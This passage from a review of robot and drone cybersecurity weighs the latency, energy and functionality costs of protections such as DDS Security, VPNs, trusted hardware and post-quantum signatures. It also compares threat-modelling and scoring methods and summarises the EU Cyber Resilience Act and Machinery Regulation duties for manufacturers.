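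Kim, Smereka and colleagues (2018), in *Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2*, ran an early test of how much security slows ROS 2. They connected two laptops, each running ROS 2 in a virtual machine, and sent messages of 16 to 12,000 bytes. Over a cable, DDS Security almost doubled latency in some cases. Over Wi-Fi, it cut the data transferred per second by almost half. A virtual private network (VPN), which sends all traffic between two machines through one encrypted tunnel, usually reduced performance less.

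Mayoral-Vilches got the opposite ranking in his 2025 thesis, which compared mean latencies over a million samples. The table applies his ratios to a message that takes 0.5 milliseconds without protection and compares the resulting latencies with the time available in a fast motor loop and a slower navigation loop.

| Protection | Mean latency, relative to none | Example message | Share of a 1 ms motor loop | Share of a 20 ms navigation loop |
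|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 ms | 50% | 2.5% |
| DDS Security | 1.55 | 0.78 ms | 78% | 3.9% |
| VPN | 3.06 | 1.53 ms | 153% | 7.7% |
| DDS Security and VPN | 4.19 | 2.1 ms | 210% | 10.5% |

With both protections, the message takes 2.1 milliseconds, which is far too slow for the motor loop but only about a tenth of the navigation loop's time. Even the unprotected message would use half of the motor loop's time, so a designer has good reason to run that loop on a single processor, with no network messages to encrypt.

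The change in ranking since 2018 probably has several causes. Kim and colleagues tested an early release of ROS 2, whose security software they described as immature, and an older VPN program. The networks and computers also differed. An integrator choosing between the two protections should therefore measure both on the actual robot. The integrator should record the longest delays as well as the mean, because the slowest messages make a control loop miss its deadline.

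The newest measurements show a smaller slowdown. Gambo, Islam and colleagues tested DDS Security on desktop computers as part of a prototype for hospitals (*Real-Time Patient Monitoring with Heterogeneous Systems Using DDS-Based Communication*, 2026). Over Wi-Fi, DDS Security raised average latency from about 1.9 to 2.1 milliseconds for 32-byte messages, and from about 3.5 to 4.0 milliseconds for 8,192-byte ones. The longest delays hardly changed, because the wireless link caused most of the variation. RTI, which makes the DDS software they used, supported the work.

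Over a cable, the added latency was noticeable for 32-byte messages and proportionally smaller for larger ones. Each message carries a fixed security overhead, so protecting many small messages adds more overhead than protecting a few large ones. This is a disadvantage for robots, which send many short sensor readings and motor commands.

Batching reduces this overhead by putting several readings in one packet and encrypting them together. Gambo and colleagues used it to get 30 to 41 megabits a second through a secured Wi-Fi link, almost the same as without security. But the first reading in a batch has to wait for the last. If a sensor takes 1,000 readings a second and the software sends them in batches of ten, the first waits 9 milliseconds, far longer than the encryption would have taken. Batching therefore suits logs and maps much better than motor commands.

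Ratios can also make a cost look worse than it is. *Enforcing MAVLink Safety & Security Properties Via Refined Multiparty Session Types* (2025) added security checks to MAVLink in a simulation on one computer, where a message took less than 30 microseconds to arrive. The overhead was high relative to that time, but the same overhead would be a much smaller share of the 2 to 5 milliseconds a message typically takes between a real drone and its ground station.

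Developers already accept a similar increase in latency for the convenience of ROS 2. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) reports that ROS 2 adds up to 50% to the latency of small messages, compared with using DDS directly. That is close to the 55% that DDS Security added in the thesis. All these figures apply to DDS, which is still the default in ROS 2. *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that ROS 2 has also officially supported an alternative, Zenoh, since 2025, but none of these benchmarks covers it.

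### Protected hardware

Many processors have a trusted execution environment, an area that ordinary software can neither read nor change. *CyFence* (Longari, Pozone and colleagues, 2025) uses one to guard the controller of a car's anti-lock brakes. The controller stays outside the protected area. A short program inside the area receives the sensor readings first, stores the correct settings and checks whether the brakes are behaving as the design predicts. If they are not, the program switches to a backup controller.

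Longari and colleagues argue against moving the whole controller into the protected program. A larger program is harder to verify, and it needs a way to receive updates, which an attacker could use to get in.

The brake loop runs every 5 milliseconds. On a small, fairly cheap processor, the check took 502 microseconds per cycle, or 10% of the available time. Looking up precalculated limits instead of computing them cut this to 27 microseconds, about 0.5%. Longari and colleagues call both delays negligible, which is right for these brakes but not for every robot. A drone's inner loop can tolerate a delay of about 500 microseconds at most, so a drone would need the faster version.

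In a simulated stop from 126 kilometres per hour, the most damaging attack added 27.8 metres to the braking distance without CyFence and 1 metre with it. CyFence needs a backup controller that the attacker can't reach, and the timing figures don't include that controller. It also assumes that the sensor readings are genuine, so it would not help against a spoofed sensor.

### Encrypting only some of the messages

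A designer can also save time by protecting only the messages that cross certain boundaries. In what Mayoral-Vilches calls the "castle-and-moat" approach, a VPN protects the connections between sites, and the machines inside trust each other. The "zero-trust" approach takes much more computing because every exchange needs encryption and permission, even between machines on the same network.

For the delivery drone, a reasonable compromise would be to encrypt everything that leaves the drone, authenticate commands sent between its onboard computers, and leave messages within a single processor unprotected. An eavesdropper gains little from a motor command that is obsolete a few milliseconds later, but a forged one could crash the drone. This compromise fails if outsiders can easily get onto the internal network, as they could through the open network ports of the Vision 60.

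DDS Security can authenticate messages without encrypting them, but Mayoral-Vilches notes that ROS 2's own security tools make it difficult to configure authentication and encryption separately.

Access rules, which control the messages each program may send, can also stop a robot from doing its job. The ROS 2 tools draft these rules by recording which programs are communicating at one moment, so they can miss occasional requests. When the draft is enforced, the robot may refuse legitimate actions, and developers have to read the error log, add the missing permissions and try again. A rare function, such as a recovery manoeuvre, might first fail in a customer's building. Rules are even harder to write for fleets because robots join and leave, and developers may have to allow whole groups of names at once, which weakens the rules.

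### Energy for computing and energy for hovering

Studies of drone encryption often claim energy savings without measuring energy use. *MAVSec* (2019) compared several ways of encrypting MAVLink and found that ChaCha20 used only slightly more processor time than no encryption. It concluded that ChaCha20 would save battery power, but it measured only processor use, memory and the number of packets sent. Rebolo and colleagues summarise more recent tests on a Raspberry Pi 4 connected to a Pixhawk flight controller. These tests also favoured ChaCha20 for speed when combined with authentication, but a form of AES, the most widely used encryption standard, needed the least processor time.

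The evidence for ASCON, a newer encryption method designed for small devices, is weaker. In *Analysis of Light-Weight Cryptography Algorithms for UAV-Networks*, Patel and Cherukuri (2025) recommend one version of it over AES as more efficient for drones. They base this on the running times of Python programs, but few designers would use Python for encryption on a flight controller. The averages ranged from 0.033088 to 0.033164 seconds, a difference of about 0.2%. Such similar times for such different methods suggest that the test mostly measured something else, such as the time to start each run. The study therefore doesn't show that ASCON saves energy, though it may well do so on a suitable chip.

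The best energy measurements concern post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers. In *Energy Consumption of Post-Quantum Cryptography on Constrained and General-Purpose Architectures*, Gillot, Buchanan and Tehrani (2026) measured the power use of seven Raspberry Pi computers with a power meter. They calculated the energy for each operation by subtracting the board's idle power and multiplying the rest by the operation's duration. Two of the new standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, used about as much energy as today's elliptic-curve methods. The third, SLH-DSA, used so much energy for signing on older 32-bit boards that they advise against it there. A robot that only checks signatures on updates avoids this energy use because the manufacturer does the signing.

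*On the Energy Cost of Post-Quantum Key Establishment* (2026) measured the energy ML-KEM used on a small Bluetooth board and found that estimates based only on the number of processor cycles were too low. For key generation, the estimates had to be multiplied by 1.27 to 1.62, depending on the security level.

The size of keys and signatures is the larger problem on a slow drone radio. The table shows how long they take to send over the slowest and fastest of the usual MAVLink radios. It uses the sizes that Gillot and colleagues list, with the smallest version of each post-quantum standard.

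| Item sent | Size | At 19.2 kilobits a second | At 250 kilobits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic-curve key or signature | 64 bytes | 0.03 s | 0.002 s |
| ML-KEM key | 800 bytes | 0.33 s | 0.03 s |
| ML-DSA signature | 2,420 bytes | 1.0 s | 0.08 s |
| SLH-DSA signature | 7,856 bytes | 3.3 s | 0.25 s |

Sending these items once, before take-off, will hardly affect a drone, but signing every command this way would make a slow link useless. Over faster connections, the delay can be short even in flight. In a paper on quantum-resistant authentication for drones, Yadav, Dixit and Kasbekar (2026) cite a system that let a drone broadcast its identity with post-quantum protection, adding 9 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi.

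Delay also increases energy use when the drone has to hover while it waits. A drone that hovers on 200 watts uses about 650 joules during the 3.3 seconds it takes to send the largest signature in the table. A 5-watt computer would use about 16 joules in the same time.

Le, Tran and Mengel (2026), in *Finite-Key Readiness and Authentication-Key Replenishment in QKD-Assisted UAV Edge Computing*, modelled an extreme case. Their simulated drone hovers while it exchanges new keys with two ground stations using faint pulses of light, and then processes data for both. This method of sharing keys does not rely on a mathematical problem that a future computer might solve. With the wait for keys, 95% of rounds finished within 28.7 seconds, compared with 10.4 seconds without it. The extra 18 seconds would use about 30 kilojoules, mostly for hovering, which draws 1.6 to 1.7 kilowatts, while the radios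 and key equipment together draw only tens of watts. Le and colleagues took the hovering power from measurements of a real drone but did not fly the complete system.

Extra computing can use little power compared with hovering. Suppose a drone hovers on 200 watts and its 100 watt-hour battery lasts 30 minutes. Adding a security computer that draws 5 watts raises the total to 205 watts and shortens the flight by about 44 seconds, to 29.3 minutes.

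Carrying the computer can take more power than running it. In the standard simplified model of a rotor, the power needed to hover is proportional to mass^1.5. If the drone weighs 2 kilograms and the computer 50 grams, hovering takes about 7.5 watts more. Together with the 5 watts for computing, this cuts the flight to 28.2 minutes. Encrypting on a processor that the drone already carries avoids the added weight, so a manufacturer should try that first.

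Surveys often mention these drawbacks of security measures without giving figures. *Micro Air Vehicle Link (MAVLink) in a Nutshell* (2019) warns that the weight of an add-on encryption chip reduces performance and increases power use. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2025) grades the overhead of drone defences as high or low. These grades help a designer decide what to test, but they can't show whether a particular drone will still complete its route.

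### Resisting jamming

Encryption does not stop jamming. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* recommends frequency hopping for small drones. The radio switches channels in a sequence known to both transmitter and receiver. This needs little computing or extra hardware, but a jammer that can follow the sequence may defeat it. A stronger signal also helps against jamming but drains the battery. Antenna arrays that cancel out the jammer's signal are too large and use too much power for small drones.

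A fibre-optic cable can replace the radio link. Both armies in the war in Ukraine have used drones that unwind a thin cable behind them. Jamming can't interrupt the commands or the video, and the drone sends no radio control signal for an enemy to detect. A drone that relies on GNSS can still lose its position because the cable doesn't protect its GNSS receiver.

The cable limits the drone's range and adds weight. A kilometre of ordinary coated fibre weighs roughly 70 grams, so 10 kilometres adds about 0.7 kilograms, not counting the spool. By the same simplified model, the 2-kilogram drone would need about 314 watts to hover with the full cable on board, and its battery would last 19 minutes instead of 30. The load gets lighter as the cable unwinds, but the cable can snag on trees or break, and it is hard to reuse. These drawbacks may be acceptable for a military drone on a one-way flight,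 but a delivery company could not leave kilometres of fibre across a city's streets after every delivery.

### Updates, repairs and owners' changes

Nobody in the studies covered here has measured what security costs in lost functionality, so the arguments rest on examples.

If a robot accepts only software signed by the manufacturer, an intruder can't install a harmful version, but the owner can't install an improved one either. A university that buys a robot for research may need to replace the software that the signature protects. Unitree faced this conflict over the flaw it expected to leave in the education version of the Go2.

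A manufacturer can reduce the conflict by letting owners approve their own software after pressing a button inside the casing. This would still keep out remote attackers, but not a thief or dishonest employee with physical access to the robot. The option therefore suits a laboratory robot better than one that works alone on the street.

Remote access creates a similar problem. A technician connecting from another country can diagnose a stopped factory arm in minutes, while travelling to the site may take a day. But a connection that is always open also gives intruders a way in. The operator can switch it on only for repairs, which adds a short delay and requires someone on site. The operator can also limit the technician's permissions. In Rebolo and colleagues' system, each credential lists the operations its holder may perform and when it expires. A similar credential could let a technician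 read an arm's error log for two hours without letting them move the arm.

In factories, updates are often the most expensive security measure because the robot has to stop. Suppose an update takes 30 minutes and the production line earns 10,000 dollars an hour. Installing it immediately costs 5,000 dollars and risks breaking a working program. Waiting for the next planned stoppage avoids most of that loss but leaves the robot vulnerable until then. The case for waiting is much stronger if the operator can block the attack another way, such as by turning off the vulnerable service, as many users of Universal Robots arms could.

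Security keys and certificates also need maintenance. When a certificate expires, a robot that rejects it may stop communicating with its own parts. Mayoral-Vilches lists replacing keys and certificates with little downtime among the unsolved problems of the ROS 2 tools.

### Protections that cost almost nothing

Several of the protections missing in the case reports would have had no noticeable effect on performance. A manufacturer can give each robot its own password at the factory without affecting the control loop. Giving each robot its own keys doesn't affect the loop either, because encrypting with a unique key takes no longer than with a shared one.

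Checking that an account owns a robot requires a database lookup in the cloud. Even if the lookup added a few milliseconds to every command, the delay would be hard to notice on a mobile connection that already takes nearly 100 milliseconds. This is an estimate, because researchers have had little reason to benchmark such a short delay.

The remaining costs are mostly administrative. Owners lose passwords and call for help. Someone who buys a used robot needs the previous owner to release it, or the manufacturer to accept other proof of the sale. The manufacturer has to pay staff to handle these cases, but the robot's speed and battery life don't change.

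## Models for choosing which levels to protect

A manufacturer that has given every robot its own password and made the other cheap fixes still has to decide which levels to spend the rest of its security budget on. Several methods, from checklists to game-theoretic models, can help it compare the levels. All of them depend on someone's estimate of what attackers can do.

### Listing the threats

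Most methods start with threat modelling, in which engineers draw the system and list the ways somebody could attack it. Karachristou and Clark work through an example in *Impact of security on safety*, part of the University of York's guide to robot arms. In their example, an operator puts a metal part on a loading station, and the arm carries it to a welder and back. A computer sends commands to the arm, and the operator controls the cell from a handheld panel called a teach pendant. The cell connects to the factory's internal network but not to the internet.

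The procedure has six steps: draw the system, state the security requirements, identify the people, assets and entry points, list the threats, choose protections, and check whether the protections create new threats. The last step matters because a protection can add an entry point, as a camera that recognises authorised users does. The fourth step uses STRIDE, a checklist named after the initials of its six categories: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (hiding or denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service (stopping the system from working) and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one should not have).

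The result is a list of 53 threats and 12 protections, with no costs and no ranking. Cutting the robot's power appears alongside replacing its start-up software, although the software change is much harder to notice. The list still helps with a budget because it shows which protections cover many threats. For example, a limit on joint commands works no matter who sends them. It works even against a current employee, the kind of attacker that Karachristou and Clark consider hardest to plan for.

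Engineers can apply STRIDE to each component or to each exchange between components. A controlled experiment reported in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) found no significant difference in productivity or precision between the two approaches. For robots controlled by language models, *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026) examines the exchanges between components and also traces attacks that pass through several parts of the robot, which a list of separate threats can miss.

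### Attack trees and the cheapest route

An attack tree puts the attacker's goal at the top and breaks it down into ways of reaching it. Some branches are alternatives, so the attacker needs only the cheapest. Others are all required steps, so their costs add up. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) shows how to find the most damaging attack for a given budget and the cheapest attack that does a given amount of damage.

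Suppose an attacker wants to take control of the welding arm and has three routes, with invented costs. Breaking in over the factory network costs $4,000. Getting into the building costs $7,000 and obtaining the pendant's password another $3,000, for a total of $10,000. Planting harmful code in a supplier's update costs $20,000. The attacker will choose the network because it is the cheapest route.

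Suppose also that every thousand dollars the defender spends on a route makes it a thousand dollars more expensive to attack. At first, the defender can raise the attacker's cost only by spending on the network route. Once that cost reaches 10, the building is just as cheap to attack, so the defender has to strengthen both routes to raise it further. Beyond 20, the defender has to strengthen all three. The table compares three ways of spending the same budget.

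| Defender's budget | Attacker's cost, all spent on the network | Attacker's cost, split equally | Attacker's cost, always strengthening the cheapest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| 12 | 10 | 8 | 13 |
| 26 | 10 | 12.7 | 20 |

A protection that applies to every route can do better than any of these. If a limit on joint commands cost 5 and added 5 to the cost of each of the three routes, the attacker's cost would rise from 4 to 9. Spending the same 5 on the network route would raise the attacker's cost just as much at first, but the limit would keep raising it after the other routes became the cheapest.

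### Security games

The welding example is a simple security game, in which a defender chooses protections and an attacker then picks the best remaining route. Such games are most useful when the defender can't watch everything. For example, an operator might have time for only one check a night, of either the cloud log-ins or the robots' ports. An unnoticed attack does 30 units of harm through the cloud and 10 through a port, but a check of the route being attacked stops the attack.

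An operator who always checks the cloud will lose 10, because the attacker will use a port. An operator who chooses at random each night, checking the cloud three-quarters of the time and the port otherwise, loses an average of 7.5 whether the attacker uses the cloud (a quarter of 30) or the port (three-quarters of 10). Even an attacker who knows these odds can't tell which one the operator will check on a given night.

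*Cybersecurity in Robotics* (Zhu, Rass and colleagues, 2021) describes a game called Cut-the-Rope, in which an intruder moves unseen through a robot's network. In the example, the intruder controls one of three computers and wants to take over another, with ten possible positions along the way. The intruder can advance at any time, at a known average rate. The defender inspects one position at regular intervals. If the intruder has already passed that position, the inspection removes the foothold and sends the intruder back.

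Every path in this example ends with the same flaw on the target computer, so the best plan is to inspect that computer constantly. The intruder then has a 0.1% chance of holding the target and a 22.8% chance of being at one of the earlier positions. Zhu and colleagues warn that moving some inspections to reduce the 22.8% would make the target less safe. They also warn against guarding only the route that the model predicts, because other routes may be equally good for the intruder. Repairing the flaw permanently would be better than any inspection plan, though they doubt this will often be possible.

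The game's guarantee covers only the routes included in the model. Sabouri describes one that is easy to leave out, in which an attacker tampers with the set-up tools before installation and can then get the keys even if the operator configures DDS Security correctly. *Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats using Game-Theory* (2022) plans for the worst case instead of guessing where the intruder is, but its method also needs a complete map of the routes.

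### Defence in depth and zones

Since any one protection can fail, engineers often place several along the same attack route, which is called defence in depth. If three protections each stop 80% of attacks independently, only 0.8% of attacks get past all three. But the three protect little better than one if the same stolen password opens them all. A second protection on the network route also does not stop an attacker who walks into the building.

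IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial control systems, assigns protection by area. *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (2026) explains that a zone is a group of equipment with similar security needs, and a conduit is a connection between zones, where the strongest controls belong. Each zone gets a target security level from 1 to 4. Level 1 protects against accidents and casual misuse, and level 4 protects against highly skilled, well-funded attackers such as states. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (2025) applies the method to self-driving forestry machines.

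In the welding factory, the arm, its computer and the pendant might form a zone with a target level of 3, while the office network has a target level of 1. The owner would then pay for strong protection only where a break-in could move the arm. But as *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026) points out, the level is only a target and does not determine which rules to enforce. Two factories with the same target could therefore spend their money differently.

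Zones also fail if the connections between them are weak. Zhu and colleagues describe an experimental factory with six identical Universal Robots arms and a network divided into five levels, partly following IEC 62443. Researchers playing the attacker started on a developer's computer on the office side. They could use flaws in the ROS software to reach the central control station and command the arms from there. The network did not restrict this station because it coordinated the other machines.

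The researchers also took over an arm's controller that had default settings and known, unpatched flaws, and could attack the rest of the network from it. A controller protected by Alias Robotics' Robot Immune System resisted. They designed the factory and chose which machines to harden, so the test shows how segmentation can fail but not how often it does in real factories.

### Scores for three humanoids

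Surve and colleagues built a security score from their seven-layer model of humanoid robots. They rate each of the 39 attacks for likelihood and impact, from 0 to 1, and multiply the two to get a severity. They leave out attacks that don't apply to the robot being scored. They then rate how well each of the 35 defences can stop each attack and how fully the manufacturer has installed it, and multiply those two ratings.

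Defences against the same attack are combined as if they were independent. Suppose one defence would stop 75% of an attack if fully installed but is only half installed, so it covers 37.5%. A second is fully installed and covers 50%. Together they cover 1 − (0.625 × 0.5), or about 69%. The final score is the average coverage across all attacks, weighted by severity.

| Robot | Score | Main weaknesses in the assessment |
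|---|---|---|
| Digit (Agility Robotics) | 79.5% | Exploiting its training goals; disrupting its timing |
| G1 EDU (Unitree) | 48.9% | Unauthorised access to its interfaces; tampering while it runs; attacks on its AI models |
| Pepper (SoftBank) | 39.9% | Replayed messages; denial of service; manipulation of data buffers |

Surve and colleagues scored the robots from data sheets and official documentation and did not attack any of them, so Digit's score of 79.5% does not measure the share of attacks it would survive. A manufacturer that describes its defences well could also score higher than an equally secure competitor. The researchers advise against using the scores to rank robots with very different abilities, since a simple robot can score well just by lacking the parts that attackers target. The separate scores for each layer are more useful for setting a budget, because they show a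 manufacturer where its own robot is weakest.

To allow for uncertainty, the researchers recalculated the scores 1,000 times, randomly varying the inputs by up to 25%. The scores changed by only about 3 to 4 points. This is weak evidence that the scores are reliable, because random errors in dozens of ratings largely cancel out. If every defence were exaggerated in the documentation, the errors would all shift the score in the same direction. An expert's estimate of how likely an attack is could also easily be wrong by a factor of ten, far more than the 25% tested.

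### One cloud flaw or twenty local attacks

None of these methods automatically accounts for the number of robots that one attack can reach. Suppose a company has 10,000 robots, and each year there is a 1% chance that an attacker uses a cloud flaw to take over all of them. That gives an average of 100 robots taken over a year. If attackers with lasers or false GNSS signals manage 20 local attacks a year, each affecting one robot, the cloud looks five times as important.

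The ranking reverses if a local attack does more than five times as much harm as a cloud takeover. The following example also uses invented numbers. A cloud takeover lets a stranger watch through a camera, while a sensor attack makes the robot crash into something expensive. For simplicity, each protection stops all the attacks it is meant for.

| | Cloud flaw | Local sensor attacks |
|---|---|---|
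| Expected takeovers or attacks a year | 100 | 20 |
| Harm from each | $200 | $50,000 |
| Expected harm a year | $20,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Cost of protection | $5,000 for one repair | $100,000, at $10 a robot |
| Harm prevented in the first year per dollar spent | $4 | $10 |

Both protections are worth buying here, but a company that can afford only the cloud repair should still make it. The sensor attacks cost about the same every year, whereas the cloud flaw costs nothing in most years and $2 million in a bad one. A small company that could not survive the bad year has good reason to give the cloud flaw more weight than its average cost alone would justify.

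### Where the numbers come from

Too few attacks on robots have been recorded to estimate most of these probabilities from data. Surve and colleagues took their likelihoods from published flaws, threat reports and expert judgement. Zhu and colleagues suggest using severity scores when the defender does not know how fast an intruder advances, though these scores measure severity rather than speed. They acknowledge that engineers and even security specialists may find it hard to quantify security.

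A bad guess can waste the whole budget. If the network route to the welding arm cost the attacker 12 instead of 4, spending 6 to protect it would achieve nothing, because the building would already be the cheapest route at 10. If the yearly chance of the cloud attack were 0.1%, the expected number of takeovers would fall from 100 to 10, below the 20 sensor attacks. A designer should therefore repeat the calculation with each guess ten times higher and ten times lower, and start with the protections that still look worthwhile.

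Experts also disagree. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), a study of AI software, two assessors rated the strength of 30 protections from 0 to 3 and agreed on 60% of them. Clear instructions seem to help. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), which concerns payments by AI agents, participants who had practised on two examples put threats in the same severity band as the original rater in 111 of 120 cases. But people who follow the same instructions can also make the same mistake.

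### Whether the methods agree

Scoring systems often rank the same flaws differently. Zhu and colleagues compare CVSS with RVSS, a version for robots that adds physical safety and the age of the flaw. CVSS gave 9.1 to a missing authorisation check and 8.8 to a flaw that let a nearby attacker inject commands. RVSS gave the first 7.7 and the second 10, so a manufacturer with time for only one repair would fix a different flaw depending on which system it used. A fault that stopped a ROS 2 program from quitting scored 0 on CVSS and 5.9 on RVSS.

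*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) compared four scoring systems on 600 flaws in Microsoft products. Only five flaws were in the top 100 of all four, according to a summary in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026). Four random lists of 100 would share about half a flaw on average, so the systems agree more than they would by chance, but too little to be interchangeable.

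Hellsten and colleagues made a similar comparison using a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that attackers shut down in 2015. Even two versions of CVSS differed by an average of 1.5 points on the same flaws. Some disagreement is reasonable because the scoring systems measure different things. CVSS rates a flaw's severity, while the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will exploit it within 30 days. Measures also disagreed within the humanoid assessment. Digit scored twice as high as Pepper overall, but when Surve and colleagues modelled how attacks spread between layers, one path through Digit carried a remaining risk of 0.113, compared with 0.078 for a path through Pepper.

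### Checks against later attacks

Koscinski and colleagues also compared EPSS's predictions with later attacks. Fewer than 20% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws had received an EPSS probability above 50% before they were added. They conclude that EPSS rarely predicts attacks. This is somewhat harsh, since a good forecast of rare events should seldom exceed 50%. A fairer test would take all the flaws with a forecast of, say, 10% and check whether attackers exploited about a tenth of them. Still, a company that waited for a score above 50% before repairing these flaws would usually have been too late.

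IronMiner, a scoring system from Lockheed Martin, correctly identifies 87.3% of the high-threat flaws in CISA's catalogue. But its developers built it to predict which flaws appear in that catalogue, so this figure alone doesn't show that it can predict new attacks. Lockheed Martin employs some of Hellsten's co-authors.

The models for robots have been tested even less. Surve and colleagues listed unauthorised access among the G1 EDU's main weaknesses in 2025, and the following year Laflamme found that Unitree's cloud did not check who owned the robot. This is weak evidence for the model, because the finding only loosely matches the listed weakness, involves one robot, and concerns a kind of flaw that is common in robots. None of the case reports describes a similar attempt on Digit, so the difference between its score and the G1's has not been tested.

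## What laws and standards require of makers, operators and owners

Manufacturers must meet a growing number of legal minimums when deciding which levels of a robot to protect. Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *Get Ready*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden, explain that companies have so far disclosed vulnerabilities mainly by sharing information voluntarily. The EU made some of this sharing compulsory in September 2026. Most of the EU's new duties fall on manufacturers, while operators have far fewer and household owners have almost none.

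### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, which includes nearly every robot in the case reports. It excludes medical devices such as surgical robots, road vehicles such as driverless cars, products with aviation certification, and products made exclusively for defence. It covers most small consumer drones, because manufacturers sell them without aviation certification.

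The EU's Cyber Resilience Act came into force in December 2024. Manufacturers have had to report exploited flaws since 11 September 2026, and most other duties start on 11 December 2027. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* repeated both start dates in July 2026.

A robot's cloud service counts as part of the product if the manufacturer is responsible for its design and the robot needs it to perform one of its functions. This matters a great deal for home robots because the DJI, Shark and Energize Lab flaws were all in the cloud. Many of the Act's requirements call for protections that were missing in the reported cases.

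| Requirement from December 2027 | Example of a flaw that would probably breach it |
|---|---|
| Control access, for instance by authentication | The window cleaner that obeyed any Bluetooth device |
| Secure settings by default | The default administrator password on Hookii's message server |
| Protect commands and programs from unauthorised changes | The exoskeleton's unsigned updates |
| Limit the ways in for an attacker | The maintenance service left open on Hookii's mower |
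| Give a contact address for reports, and have a policy for handling them | Hypershell's refusal to accept reports |

The technical requirements apply "where applicable", based on the manufacturer's own risk assessment. A manufacturer that leaves one out must justify the omission in its technical documentation.

The Act's list of requirements does not mention false signals to sensors. In the risk assessment, manufacturers must consider the product's conditions of use and its effects on users' health and safety, so a drone manufacturer could hardly ignore GNSS spoofing. But the Act does not specify how much protection is enough, and a manufacturer could reasonably conclude that a cheap drone needs little.

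Some provisions limit how much security measures interfere with the product's use. Automatic security updates must be on by default where suitable, but users can postpone them or turn them off, so an operator can prevent a drone from restarting in the middle of a delivery round. Where technically feasible, manufacturers must also provide security updates separately from new features, which lets owners fix a flaw without accepting other changes to how the robot works.

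Business customers can agree to less secure default settings only for a tailor-made product. Unitree may be unable to use this exception if it leaves a known flaw in the education version of its Go2, because a university that buys the standard education model has not ordered a tailor-made robot.

### Who checks the manufacturer

Most robot manufacturers will assess their own products. The Act requires stricter procedures for a list of "important" products, which includes internet-connected toys that talk or film, but not factory arms, robot vacuums or humanoids. As far as this Act is concerned, a manufacturer can sell a 40 kg humanoid after assessing it itself. The manufacturer of one of the listed toys can do the same only if it fully applies recognised standards or holds a suitable security certificate. Otherwise, an outside body must examine the toy, and the public can read that body's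 report only if the manufacturer agrees.

National authorities can check products after they go on sale. They can buy robots under a cover identity, demand internal documents and order a recall. They can also order changes to a robot that complies with the Act if it poses a significant cybersecurity risk and endangers people. A manufacturer that breaks the main rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

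Importers must check that the manufacturer has assessed the robot and prepared the documents. Distributors must check for the CE mark, which is the manufacturer's declaration that the product meets EU rules. Both must tell the manufacturer about any vulnerability they learn of. A shop that sells a Chinese vacuum under its own brand takes on all the duties of a manufacturer.

Manufacturers must also choose components carefully, including free open-source ones. If a robot maker finds a flaw in an open-source library, it has to tell the people who maintain the library, repair the flaw in its own robot and share any fix it has written. An organisation that supports open-source software for commercial use counts as a "steward", which might include a foundation behind ROS 2. Stewards need a security policy and have some reporting duties, but authorities cannot fine them.

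### How long updates must continue

The manufacturer has to repair vulnerabilities during a support period that reflects how long people are likely to use the product. This period must be at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. NIST puts the working life of industrial equipment at 10 to 15 years, so only five years of support for a factory arm would be hard to justify.

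Buyers must be able to see the month and year in which support ends before they pay. The support period appears to start when the manufacturer first supplies the robot for sale, so a robot that spends a year in a warehouse could reach its buyer with only four years left. Each security update must remain available for at least ten years after its release, which helps the owner of a robot that has been in storage.

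### What manufacturers must report

The *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out who has to report what. The platform is the website ENISA runs for these reports. Markovic (2026) confirms in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that it is now live.

A manufacturer has to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, and a full notification within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due within a month of the full notification. The reports go to ENISA and to a national response team, which normally passes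 them to other countries where the product is on sale. The manufacturer also has to tell affected users and explain how they can protect themselves.

The reporting duty under the EU Cyber Resilience Act falls on manufacturers and, to a lesser extent, open-source stewards. A factory or household that discovers an attack can report it under the Act but does not have to. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* is therefore too broad in stating that "all entities must now report".

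The reporting duty also does not cover a flaw that nobody has maliciously exploited. The researcher who demonstrated the Shark flaw on his own vacuums was not malicious, so SharkNinja could have taken the same 20 weeks to repair it without having to report it as an exploited vulnerability. An intrusion like the one at Ecovacs would very probably require a report if it happened in the EU today.

### Machinery and liability law in the EU

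The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers attacks that make a machine dangerous. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data from accidental or deliberate corruption. The machine must keep evidence of changes to that software, and its control system must withstand attacks that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. A transport robot like MiR's, with a default password on its safety controller, would have difficulty meeting these requirements.

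The regulation excludes most electrical household appliances, so it matters mainly in workplaces. There, the integrator often has a manufacturer's duties. A robot arm without a tool or a task is usually "partly completed" machinery. The integrator that turns it into a working welding cell legally becomes the manufacturer of the whole cell and has to assess its safety.

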